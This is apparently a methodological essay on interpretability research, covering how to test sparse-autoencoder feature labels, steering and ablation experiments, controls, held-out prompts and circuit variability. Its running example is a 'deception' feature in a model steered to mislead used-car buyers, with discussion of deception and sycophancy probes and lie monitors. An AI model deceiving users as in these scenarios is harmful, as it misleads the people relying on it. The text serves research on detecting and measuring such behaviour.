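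| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Only feature 578 fits the paper's description of the results as minimal changes or slight degradations. Amplifying the other two features brought GPQA accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model may often have failed to give a usable answer. The paper tests only one strength, and amplifying even a genuine reasoning feature that much might disrupt the model.

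A gain in accuracy would not have shown that the label was correct either. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work that improved a model's results on similar maths problems by inserting the word "wait" when the model was about to stop reasoning. The longer reasoning and small gains that Galichin and colleagues found could therefore come from features that promote such words. Ma and colleagues treat their own steering results only as supplementary evidence.

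### What the study supports

The study gives good reason not to call these features reasoning features. Many respond to a few inserted words, and the separation between reasoning and ordinary text was weak from the start. The study does not show that models or SAEs lack features for reasoning.

Ma and colleagues likewise note that their results cover only the models and SAEs they tested, and that Gemini's search for confounds was not exhaustive. They say their definition may exclude features that respond to both a cue and reasoning, and that reasoning may be spread over many features that each look unimpressive alone. They also say their theorem does not fully explain how SAEs learn.

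A later study suggests that the type of SAE matters. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The usual kind encodes the activations at each token separately, but one of theirs, Mean-Chunk, first averages the activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. They looked for features for five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, and tested them on new texts without the usual cue words. The Mean-Chunk feature for backtracking was active on 66% of these texts, compared with under 5% for the features from two token-level SAEs.

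This is encouraging, but the test was harder for the token-level SAEs than for Mean-Chunk. The instructions for writing the test texts listed words linked to the token-level SAEs' features, to be removed from texts with reasoning and kept in texts without it, but included no such list for Mean-Chunk. The main summary score is also easy to misread, because a feature that is never active would score 50%. The score averages the share of cue-free reasoning texts that a feature detects and the share of texts with cues but no reasoning that it correctly ignores. The two token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%, and three versions of another passage-level SAE scored only 59.2–64.0%.

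### Testing a label against a rival

The test design in *Beyond Token Scale* is a good model for other labels. Its authors contrast "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which is backtracking without "wait", with "Please wait by the entrance", which is the reverse. The same can be done for a "deception" feature found with prompts about keeping secrets:

1. Write down the label and a rival that would explain the same results. Here the label is "deception" and the rival is "talk of secrecy". A search like Gemini's is a good source of rivals, as long as its texts are not reused in the test.
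2. Write texts that fit only one of them. A man who repaired a crashed car tells a buyer that it has never been in an accident. This is deception with no mention of secrecy. A nurse truthfully explains that patient files are confidential. This is talk of secrecy without deception. Match the two sets for length, format and source, and write at least 100 independent texts for each.
3. Have people check the texts without seeing the activations. They should also rate some obvious cases of deception and some obvious cases without it, to show that they can tell the difference.
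4. Fix the threshold for calling the feature active. Wang, Yang and colleagues set theirs using 208 ordinary documents, so that no more than 5% counted as active.
5. Set the pass mark before running the test. For example, the feature must be active on at least 70 of the 100 deceptive texts and at most 10 of the 100 secrecy texts.
6. Run the same procedure on a feature with an undisputed label and on one that plainly tracks a single word, with suitable texts for each. The first should pass and the second should fail.

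The right pass mark depends on the claim. Someone who wants to use the feature to flag conversations for review may accept some missed lies but very few false alarms, but a claim that the feature represents deception in general requires it to detect most lies. At least 59 of 100 independent texts have to activate the feature to rule out a true rate of 50% or less at the 5% significance level.

The results also show what to do with the label:

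| Deception without secrecy | Secrecy without deception | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | "Deception" survives this rival |
| Inactive | Active | "Secrecy" is the better label |
| Active | Active | The feature responds to either, or to something they share |
| Inactive | Inactive | The feature may need both, or track something else in the original prompts |

If the feature responds to either, its activation alone doesn't show that a model is deceiving anyone. If it responds to neither, the researcher can add texts that contain both and see whether the activation returns. Whenever a result leads her to a new label, she needs to test that label on new texts.

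## Running an intervention that could fail

A feature can pass every test of its label on text and still have no effect on what the model does. Steering seems to address this problem, and it also provides the best defence of reusing the prompts that were used to pick the feature. When a researcher steers by adding a "deception" feature's direction to the activations and the model lies more often, the prompts' topic and format cannot explain the difference, because the prompts are the same with and without steering. If she samples enough answers and they are coherent, steering did cause more lying on those prompts, even if she also used them to pick the feature.

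This defence is sound but incomplete. Selection may still have inflated the effect, the label may be wrong, and the effect may disappear on other prompts. The model may also not use the direction when nobody steers it. A better intervention can help check whether the label is right and what the model does without steering.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and evidence at one level does not settle questions at the next. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the levels to interpretability, with refusal as their example:

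| Level | Question | What an answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations go with refusals? | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them has this effect under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it works on new jailbreaks |
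| Counterfactual | On this one prompt, which the model wrongly answered, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have worked on this prompt | It would work on others |

Steering belongs to the second level. Joshi and colleagues regard claims at the third level as largely unverifiable at present. That seems too pessimistic for simple cases, because a model, unlike a patient, can be run twice on the same input with one thing changed. Deciding what to change is difficult. "Without the deception feature" could mean setting its activation to zero or to its average, and later layers could be left to adjust or held fixed, and these choices can give different answers.

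They also describe how researchers infer "the model has a refusal variable" from "adding this direction changes how often the model refuses". On their account, steering identifies a control handle, something a researcher can use to change the behaviour. The direction may mix several concepts, and other directions may also work. To show that the model has such a variable, they would want the direction to work on other kinds of text, have specific effects and combine sensibly with the rest of the model's computation.

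### Sufficiency, necessity and natural use

A claim that a feature causes deception can mean three different things:

| Claim | Meaning | Test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Adding the feature is enough to produce deception | Steer on prompts that the model answers honestly | No more lies than with control directions |
| Necessity | Deception depends on the feature | Ablate it on prompts where the model deceives | The model keeps lying |
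| Natural use | The feature contributes to deception when nobody steers | Swap its activation between an honest run and a deceptive one | The behaviour does not follow the swap |

In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, measure necessity as the share of a behaviour that disappears under ablation:

necessity = 1 − (score after ablation / original score)

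If a model deceives on 40% of prompts, and on 10% after a feature is ablated, the feature's necessity is 0.75, because ablating it removed three quarters of the deception. A useful control is to ablate random components of the same size. If that reduced deception to 30%, a third of the apparent effect would come from disturbing the model, not from removing that particular feature.

A stricter test of sufficiency than the one in the table is to replace the activations of everything outside the chosen components and measure how much of the behaviour remains. A single SAE feature would almost always fail this test, because a model needs far more than one feature to write a sentence. Steering studies therefore test the weaker claim, and researchers should state this when they report them.

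A feature can contribute to a behaviour without being necessary for it. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an old and very small model, completes sentences of the form "When Mary and Tom went to the beach, Tom gave a book to". For each of 16 names, he found an SAE feature that was much more active when that name was the right answer. He then ablated these features and measured the model's margin, its score for the right name minus its score for the other name. When a feature's name was the answer, ablating that feature lowered the margin by an average of 0.67, from about 3.8. Otherwise, ablating it had almost no effect. After he ablated 15 features together, the average margin was still 3.33 and the model was right 98% of the time.

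The formula gives the 15 features a necessity of about 0.10 if the score is the margin and 0.02 if it is accuracy, so researchers need to choose the score in advance. Munigety concludes that the model has redundant ways of finding the name. That may be true, but each of the ten strongest features, at least, responded to a different name, so most of the 15 were irrelevant on any one prompt. Testing whether the model needs these features to answer "Mary" would require ablating all the features that respond to Mary.

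Among the ten strongest features, those that best separated the two roles of a name tended to have the smallest effects (r = −0.56). With only ten features, a correlation that strong would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence. Rewording the sentences reduced the ablation effects from 0.89 to 0.42, even though the features remained almost as active. A feature can therefore keep working as a detector after losing much of its causal effect.

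### Steering that the model would never do itself

The size of the push matters when steering is used as evidence of what a model does naturally. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering with the changes that occur in a model without intervention. They gave Llama ten English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word to translate. For Qwen, the task was turning verbs into the past tense. They also shuffled the answers in the examples, pairing "dog" with the Spanish for "cat", for instance, so that the examples no longer showed the task. Then they tried to restore the right answer to the shuffled prompt by changing the activations at its last token.

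As a reference, they copied in the activations from the correct prompt at one layer and at every later one, which made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 new prompts. They measured other interventions as a share of the gain this produced:

| Change at the last token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own activation, one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
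| Steering vector, full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Other directions, enlarged to full strength | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

"Natural size" is the distance between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts. The full-strength vector was 77 times that size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. It worked, but not by recreating the activation the model reaches when the examples are correct. In Llama, one of the other directions was the direction of the natural change itself, and enlarging that change to full strength achieved almost nothing.

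The model's own activation also failed when inserted at only one layer. So a natural-sized change at that layer and token may never be enough, perhaps because later layers attend to the shuffled examples again. This kind of steering can therefore work without imitating the model, but the model may still use the direction somewhere. The experiment also covers only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

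Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions can produce unnatural activations even when each part is natural. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius r. A point that combines the horizontal position of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical position of its topmost point is √2 · r from the centre, outside the disc. They found unnatural activations with three common methods, including replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions.

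Steering can create activations that the model would not produce on its own. This is harmless if the difference has no effect on later layers. But an unnatural activation can also switch on a pathway that the model does not normally use for the task, and that pathway can produce the behaviour the researcher expected. Grant and colleagues constructed small examples in which this happens, but they do not show how often it happens in large models. The risk is therefore a reason to test at strengths the feature reaches naturally, rather than to dismiss steering results.

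A simple precaution is to record the feature's activations when the model deceives without steering. If they never exceed 8, the paper should report the effect of adding the feature at 8 as well as at 80. If adding it at 8 doesn't make the model deceive, the result at 80 would still show a way to control the model, but the claim that the feature causes deception without steering would be weaker.

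### An edit that the model goes on to use

Shih and colleagues also give an example of strong evidence for natural use. They fine-tuned language models to track a position through a series of moves and write it down after each move. Part of the position was a yes-or-no value that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers edited the activations where the model had just written this value to represent the opposite value, but left the written text unchanged.

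If the edit changed what the model was tracking, the model should apply the next move to the edited position. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match. An edit that only favoured one answer would not have produced this pattern.

On the first version, ordinary steering also reached the intended next position in 64% of cases, but it changed the activations differently from the successful edit, which the outputs alone might not have revealed. The steering direction had a cosine of only about 0.25 with the edit, and most of the change it made lay outside the part of the activations that the edit had used.

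One could adapt this test to a deception feature by varying which answer is the lie. Suppose the model is selling a car that has been in an accident. If the buyer asks, "Has it ever been in an accident?", the lie is "no". If the buyer asks, "Is it accident-free?", the lie is "yes". Steering with a deception feature should produce both lies, while steering with a feature for denial would produce "no" both times. The deception feature should also make the model lie about damp when it is letting a flat. These results would not prove that the model uses the feature without steering, but they would rule out some simple alternative explanations for why steering appears to cause deception.

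Whether it matters that a model normally uses a feature depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view from Nanda and others that researchers should judge methods by their results on well-chosen practical tasks. Someone who only wants to stop a model from lying can subtract a direction that works, whatever the model normally does with it. But Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere. For example, a monitor for lying needs a feature that is active when the model lies without steering. If steering with a feature produces lies through an unusual mechanism, the feature may be inactive during ordinary lies.

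### One feature at five strengths

Most steering studies report one feature at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that this is one cell of a larger grid, which also covers other strengths, groups of features and random directions. They worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small model that tends to talk about consciousness and existence when asked open-ended questions, such as what fascinates it. They sampled answers to 20 such questions and 20 practical requests, then ranked sparse-autoencoder features by how strongly each was associated with the philosophical vocabulary.

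They had labelled one high-ranking feature "AI self-disclaimer", because it was most active on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They steered with it at five strengths while asking the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", and sampled 96 answers at each:

| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Flagged as broken | Variety of words | Intact answers |
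|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 90% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1.00 | 93% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 13% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

Strength is the length of the added vector. For comparison, the activations have an average length of about 1,577. Word variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, relative to the same ratio without steering. An answer is intact if it has high word variety and repeats no five-word phrase.

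Amplifying a feature for disclaimers should not make disclaimers rarer. But when this one was amplified at +500, Qwen wrote fewer of them and instead used a contemplative voice, as in "I ponder on the nature of thought". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the disclaimer and the contemplative voice are two forms of one direction, and that the feature's label describes only the disclaimer.

The label may have been wrong from the start. In a later blind test, Claude Opus 4.7 named the feature from four of its strongest unsteered examples. In both runs, it described introspective reflection and did not mention disclaimers. An "introspection" label would have predicted more contemplation at +500. In either case, a single test at −1,000 would have seemed to confirm the wrong label, because the disclaimers almost disappeared.

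Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were intact, so the result on Qwen is weak evidence of a second coherent voice. A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Subtracting it at a strength of 200 raised the share of answers in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%, with 89% of the answers intact. The paper describes the new voice as replacing the disclaimer, but 61% of the answers still contained one, down from 97%, so most answers had both.

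### Three features together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then steered Qwen with three features they had labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder". Recipes and repair instructions stayed readable when they suppressed any one feature at a strength of 500. When they suppressed all three at that strength, some answers were laid out like recipes but filled with invented codes such as "Vc. 100+", and an explanation of car engines repeated "high-pressure".

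Three pushes add up to a larger one. Together, these had a length of about 955, so the fair comparison is with a single push of about 1,000. The researchers compared the three features with one of them alone, with 50 random directions and with five other sets of three features, all at a size that disturbed the activations about equally:

| Suppressed in Qwen | Answers with placeholder codes | Flagged as broken | Variety of words |
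|---|---|---|---|
| The three features | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Philosophy of mind alone | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| Random directions | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Other sets of three | 0 of 360 | 8.3–54.2% | 0.30–1.17 |

The difference between 7 of 72 and 6 of 2,400 is far too large to be due to chance alone if the answers are independent. It also shows that size does not explain this kind of collapse. But the count of placeholder codes favours the conclusion, because the detector seems to have been written to catch the kind of damage found in the three-feature condition. It looks for capital letters in brackets and for "Vc." followed by a number, and both appear in the answers the paper quotes from that condition. On the two general measures, the three features did little more harm than random directions, and some of the other sets did far more. The result on Qwen is therefore more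 about the kind of damage than the amount.

The results from the other models are firmer on this point because they rest on a general detector of broken text. In Gemma, amplifying three features broke 58.3% of answers to practical requests, compared with 1.7% for random directions of the same size. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing three features broke 20.8% of answers, and random directions broke none. However, suppressing one of the Llama features alone at matched size broke 12.5%, and 24 answers per condition are too few to distinguish that from 20.8%. The effect of combining features may therefore be partly due to the size of the intervention.

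The prompts also limit the conclusions. Most of the steering used only six: three open-ended questions and three practical requests, for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre. All six came from the 40 used to select the features. Of the seven answers with placeholder codes, four were soup recipes and two were tyre instructions. The reuse is less serious here than in the persona study, where the researchers chose features by their steering effects, because Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did not rank features by how much they damaged recipes. But three practical requests are very few, however many answers the model gives to each.

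On eight held-out open-ended questions, suppressing the philosophy feature cut the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary from 64.6% to zero, with no broken answers. As before, steering the disclaimer feature at +500 reduced disclaimers, this time from 23% of answers to 2%. Two of the single-feature results therefore held on new questions of the same kind. Nobody tested the three-feature collapse on new practical requests.

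### Choosing the controls

Each control tests a different alternative explanation:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random directions of the same size | Any push this large would do it |
| Random features from the same candidate list | Any feature on the list would do it |
| Directions for other behaviours, at the same size | Any meaningful direction would do it |
| A range of strengths, positive and negative | The effect belongs to one setting |
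| Unrelated tasks | The model is generally impaired |
| Several measures of coherence | Broken text is being counted as the behaviour |

Random directions are the most common control, but they are often easy to beat. *Angular Steering* (2025) describes a method that rotates activations within a plane, and when both directions of the plane were random, rotation had little or no effect in five of six models. Beating a random direction is not enough to show that a steering vector's effect is specific to its task. In the past-tense experiment on Qwen, the steering vector had an effect of 0.544 and the random direction only 0.175, but a vector built for a different task and enlarged to the same size as the steering vector had an effect of at least 0.61.

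Random features from the candidate list are a harder test, because they come from the same SAE and also differ between the two sides of the contrast. Vetter and colleagues compared their selected persona features with 50 features chosen at random from the 200 that had changed most. The best of many features should still be compared with the best of an equal number of controls.

The interventions being compared should also match in size. Researchers often use the same multiplier for every direction, but this doesn't match the sizes when they combine features or when the features' vectors differ in length. It is better to measure how far each intervention moves the activations and how much it changes their direction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report the ratio of the activations' length after steering to their length before, and the cosine between the original and steered activations.

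Barez and colleagues account for effects on unrelated tasks with a specificity score, which is the intervention's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and on a set of other behaviours, ignoring signs. If steering raises deception by 30 points, refusals by 10 and factual errors by 20, specificity is 30/60, or 0.5. An intervention that affected all three equally would score 0.33. The score depends heavily on which other behaviours are included, so a researcher can raise it by choosing ones that no intervention would affect. She should therefore include the most plausible alternatives to the feature's label, such as role-play and following instructions, and settle the list before the test.

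### Detecting broken text

A steered model can score well on a behaviour by repeating the words that a grader looks for. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified three Qwen features at a strength of 500, 89% of answers to practical requests contained philosophical vocabulary, and a standard detector flagged none as broken. Yet the answers had about a third of the normal variety of words, and none was intact.

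That detector flags an answer if it is shorter than 20 characters, repeats one word six times in a row or repeats one character 21 times. It misses an answer that keeps repeating the same phrase. Some researchers instead measure how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model, assuming that broken text is improbable. This measure can score repetitive text as less broken than a coherent change of voice, because repetition is easier to predict.

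Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran a preregistered search of 50 Qwen features for other changes of voice. Their rule, which used the standard detector and the improbability measure, picked out one feature, whose steered answers were single words separated by commas. It missed the disclaimer feature that had prompted the search. The search therefore provides little evidence about how often labels fail in this way.

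Measuring word variety can also miss problems. Steering one of the other sets of three features produced more varied text than normal, but the standard detector flagged 54% of it. It is best to use both measures on answers of similar length and to have someone read a random sample without knowing which answers were steered.

An intervention can give a clean result. In Llama, amplifying one feature put vocabulary about AI and science into 50–80% of answers to the three practical requests, where it otherwise never appeared. Word variety was slightly above normal and 83% of the answers were intact, so this is good evidence that amplifying the feature is sufficient to produce that vocabulary on those requests.

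### Assumptions that papers leave out

Even a well-controlled experiment supports a causal claim only under certain conditions, which statisticians call identification assumptions. For instance, if steering with an SAE feature changes how often a model lies, this shows that the feature's direction affects lying. Concluding that the model's own deception feature controls lying also requires assuming that the SAE divides the activations as the model does. A different paper with the short title *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites evidence against that assumption. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same model, about a third of the features in the larger one were missing from the smaller one.

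Lin and Liu checked whether ten well-known interpretability papers state the assumptions needed to support causal claims. None had a section devoted to these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Eight papers used a measure of success, such as the effect of an ablation, as support for a causal claim. Three of these added caveats, but the other five didn't say what else would have to be true for the claim to hold. The remaining two papers, which distinguished the measure from the causal claim, were about how these methods fail.

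One person coded the ten papers, which the researchers had selected deliberately, so the counts do not show how common the problem is. In a larger audit, two coders worked from the titles, abstracts and basic details, such as the venue, of 30 papers. They found no dedicated section in any of them, but an abstract would rarely reveal whether a paper has one, so this result is nearly worthless as evidence about the full texts. The coders judged that 19 to 26 of the 30 papers substituted a measure of success for the missing assumptions, depending on how disagreements were settled. They agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

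Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That share depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues treat "encodes" as a possible counterfactual claim, but many researchers may use it more loosely. Neither audit shows that the underlying findings are wrong, but together they make it likely that readers often have to work out for themselves what a causal claim assumes.

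Lin and Liu propose that authors say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and how they support it, then list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if it failed. For a deception feature, the statement could be short:

"Steering with this feature, at strengths up to its highest natural activation, makes the model mislead buyers more often in conversations about used cars. We assume that our grader can tell a misleading answer from a theatrical one, and that steering works through the same later layers as the feature's ordinary activation. We tested the second assumption by swapping the feature's activation between honest and deceptive runs. If the swap had not changed the model's behaviour, we would claim only that this direction can make the model mislead buyers when we steer with it."

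## Testing on new kinds of prompts

The claim about used cars covers one kind of conversation. To claim that a feature causes deception in general, a researcher has to test it on kinds of prompts she did not use to choose it, and a random split does not provide these.

### Degrees of held-out testing

Suppose she found a "deception" feature using chats in which the system prompt tells the model to play a dishonest car dealer. She could test it on six kinds of new prompts, listed here roughly from the weakest test to the strongest, with what each can expose:

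| New prompts | Example | Chance | Confound | Limited reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New samples | More car dealers from the same templates | Yes | No | No |
| Paraphrases | The same prompts, reworded by someone else | In part | Wording | One wording |
| New topics | Dishonest estate agents and pharmacists | Yes | Topic | One topic |
| New formats | Emails instead of chats | Yes | Format, length | One format |
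| New elicitation | A sales target, with no instruction to lie | Yes | The instruction, the role | Lying on request |
| Natural cases | Lies found in logs of ordinary use | Yes | Most quirks of purpose-written prompts | Purpose-written prompts |

In one respect paraphrases are weaker than new samples, because luck with particular scenarios can carry over to reworded versions of them.

Passing a test on new kinds of prompts rules out a confound only if the confound is absent from those prompts. Suppose the deceptive chats were all longer than the honest ones. If the deceptive emails are also all longer than the honest ones, a feature that tracks length will pass the test on emails too.

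Natural cases are closest to what a monitor would encounter, but they are rare, and someone has to establish that the model knew the truth. They also change the topic, format and elicitation at once, so a failure is hard to explain. The other tests are easier to learn from because they change one thing at a time.

### Steering vectors on slightly altered prompts

Much of the evidence on transfer comes from steering vectors, which are directions computed from pairs of prompts or answers. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested them on 40 datasets of two-option questions, each about one behaviour or attitude. Each vector was the average difference in activations between the answer that matched the behaviour and the one that did not. They steered at seven strengths and measured how much the model's preference for the matching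 answer grew.

For several datasets, steering pushed the model's answers the wrong way on almost half of the questions. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would do the same on about half. The test used only new samples of the same kind of question, which is the weakest test in the table.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the matching answer was A or B, and Yes or No where that applied. Many vectors still worked much better when the matching answer was one letter or word rather than the other, and which one worked better differed between datasets. Balancing a dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that the vector will work equally well on both halves.

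They then added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering mostly still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well before, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama 2 7B and 0.694 for Qwen 1.5 14B, but the effects were smaller on average, especially for Qwen. Vectors tended to transfer less well when the instruction changed the unsteered model's behaviour. This correlation was weak (−0.26 and −0.46), but it matters because people usually steer a model towards something it would not otherwise do. The tests kept the same questions and two-option format, so they did not measure transfer between formats.

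### What predicts reliable steering

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked in the training pairs for signs that steering would be unreliable. They used 36 datasets of the same type with Llama 2 7B, computed each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering moved about a third of the answers the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

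Two measurements predicted which datasets would produce vectors that steer well. One is directional agreement, the cosine between each pair's difference and the overall vector. The other is how well the two kinds of answers separate along that vector, measured by Cohen's d. When both are low, the pairs do not share a clear direction, and the average of their differences represents none of them well.

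*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer follow-up, gives more detail on seven ways of writing the training prompts, which differ in whether they include an instruction, worked examples and the answer. With each, steering moved between 29% and 43% of answers in the wrong direction. The share was 9.5% to 22.5% for the six most steerable datasets and around half for the six least steerable.

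Vectors made in the seven ways for the same behaviour could perform about equally well on average even when they pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Their effects correlated strongly across datasets, often above 0.8, but inconsistently across individual questions, where some correlations were negative. So two vectors with the same name and the same average effect may work on different questions.

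Adding an instruction or worked examples made the pairs agree much more, but the vectors steered no better. This is probably because every pair then contains the same kind of added text, so the differences are similar whether or not they capture the behaviour.

Braun also reports that a logistic regression classifier could separate the two kinds of answers even for datasets where steering worked badly. This is little evidence that the information is present and the vector doesn't capture it, because he measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations that trained the classifier. With 4,096 dimensions, a classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

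Steering harder doesn't solve this either. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at standard strengths failed on about a quarter of prompts. A strength of 8 worked on almost all of them, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

### How an average hides the prompts that matter

Suppose a model deceives in 10% of its answers to each of 100 prompts. A researcher steers with a feature and samples many new answers:

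| Prompts | Number | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 20 | 10% | 90% | +80 |
| Sales | 50 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Factual questions | 30 | 10% | 0% | −10 |
| All | 100 | 10% | 23% | +13 |

The average rises by 13 points with a standard error of about 3.4, so the increase would be statistically significant. A paper could truthfully report that steering with the feature increases deception, even though the whole increase comes from the role-play prompts and deception falls by about 4 points on the other 80 prompts.

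The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If role-play made up 5% of the prompts and the other two kinds kept their proportions, the average effect would be close to zero. A second team using that mix could report that the feature does nothing, even though both teams would have observed the same effect on each kind of prompt.

Reporting results per prompt avoids this problem. Here the median change is zero, and the change is in the wrong direction for 30% of the prompts, which gives a very different picture from the average. A plot with one point per prompt, coloured by kind of prompt, would also show how the results vary within and between kinds.

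With ten answers before steering and ten after, however, the standard error of one prompt's change is about 13 points, so prompts will seem to respond differently even when steering affects them all equally. It would also be circular to pick out the prompts that responded most and use the same answers to report the effect on them. The researcher can instead use half of the answers to find the responsive prompts and the other half to measure the effect. If she then suspects that these prompts have role-play in common, she should write new role-play prompts to check.

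### Probes and steering beyond the training pairs

In October 2026, Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested both detection and steering on new kinds of prompts. They trained five types of probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of three behaviours: deception, recognising high-stakes situations, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). This table gives the AUROC of the best probe on each set:

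| Behaviour | Held-out training pairs | New set | What changed | New AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | AI Liar | Scenarios | 0.992 |
| Deception | 1.000 | Roleplaying | Scenarios and what makes an answer deceptive | 0.706 |
| High stakes | 0.996 | Anthropic-HH | Real conversations instead of single synthetic messages | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | Maths | Subject only | 0.879 |

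Choosing the best of five probes on each test set slightly inflates the results, but the probes clearly did best on new sets that kept the structure of the training pairs.

The two deception sets show how much structure matters. In the training pairs, the system prompt tells the model to be honest or deceptive, and the words that follow are identical. AI Liar has the same structure, since only the information in the system prompt makes an answer deceptive. A probe could do well on both by picking up traces of the system prompt in later activations. Those traces would not help on Roleplaying, where the honest and deceptive answers follow the same prompt.

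Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the model's size also explains the low score. An earlier probe trained on similar pairs reached 0.964 on Roleplaying with Llama 3.3 70B, so the training pairs cannot be the whole problem.

Steering transferred differently from detection. The researchers asked the steered model whether the assistant in an honest transcript was being deceptive. On transcripts from the training set, the difference-of-means direction at the highest strength shifted the model's answer by 1.53 times the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. The shift was only 0.05 on AI Liar, where a probe of the same type detected deception almost perfectly, and 0.35 on Roleplaying.

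Steering also had little effect on what the model wrote. On a scale of 1 to 10, it changed the judged level of deception by at most 1.4 points on either new set. For high stakes, steering raised the judged level from 4.1 to 7.5 on the training distribution, but only from 1.7 to 2.4 on real conversations. Sycophancy did rise from about 1 to 9.4 on the new maths questions, but coherence fell to 4.2. Each figure is an average of only 24 answers, scored by one language model that nobody had checked against human raters.

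### Circuits that change with the prompt

Research on circuits may explain some of this variation. A circuit is a set of model parts that together produce a behaviour. The parts may be large, such as attention heads (which move information between tokens) and MLP blocks (which process each token), or as small as single neurons.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether the same parts matter from one example to the next, and whether they matter more for their own task than for others. They studied six tasks in five models. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they picked the 10% of parts that seemed most important. They defined the task's circuit as the parts picked for at least half of the examples.

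| Parts | Share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost when ablating a task's own circuit instead of another's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The same large parts matter across examples of a task, but nearly every other task needs them too. The neurons are specific to the task, but most of those that matter for one example are not in the common set. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, SAE features behaved much like neurons. A feature can therefore be important for a task on average but matter little in many examples of it.

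Some of this inconsistency is probably measurement error. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), circuits found on random resamples of the same data overlapped by 0.561 on average, where 1 means identical circuits. The choice of method also matters. Li and Subramani estimated importance in two ways. Among large parts of the model, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Campbell and Fiske's point about methods of measurement applies here too.

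Circuits also vary systematically with a prompt's wording. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the name-completion task that Munigety used. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the two names. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by surface wording, such as an opening "While" or "Then". One attention head in GPT-2 small moved the right name to the output for both orders, but it received different information in each. Testing only whether this head matters would have missed the difference.

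Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found two groups of sentence templates for the same task, matching a verb to its subject, whose circuits in GPT-2 small barely overlapped. They argue that because nobody can list all possible templates, the effect of steering a circuit can't be reliably predicted on new ones. This seems too pessimistic, since a researcher can sample templates from the setting she cares about and estimate how often the effect carries over, although the estimate applies only to that setting.

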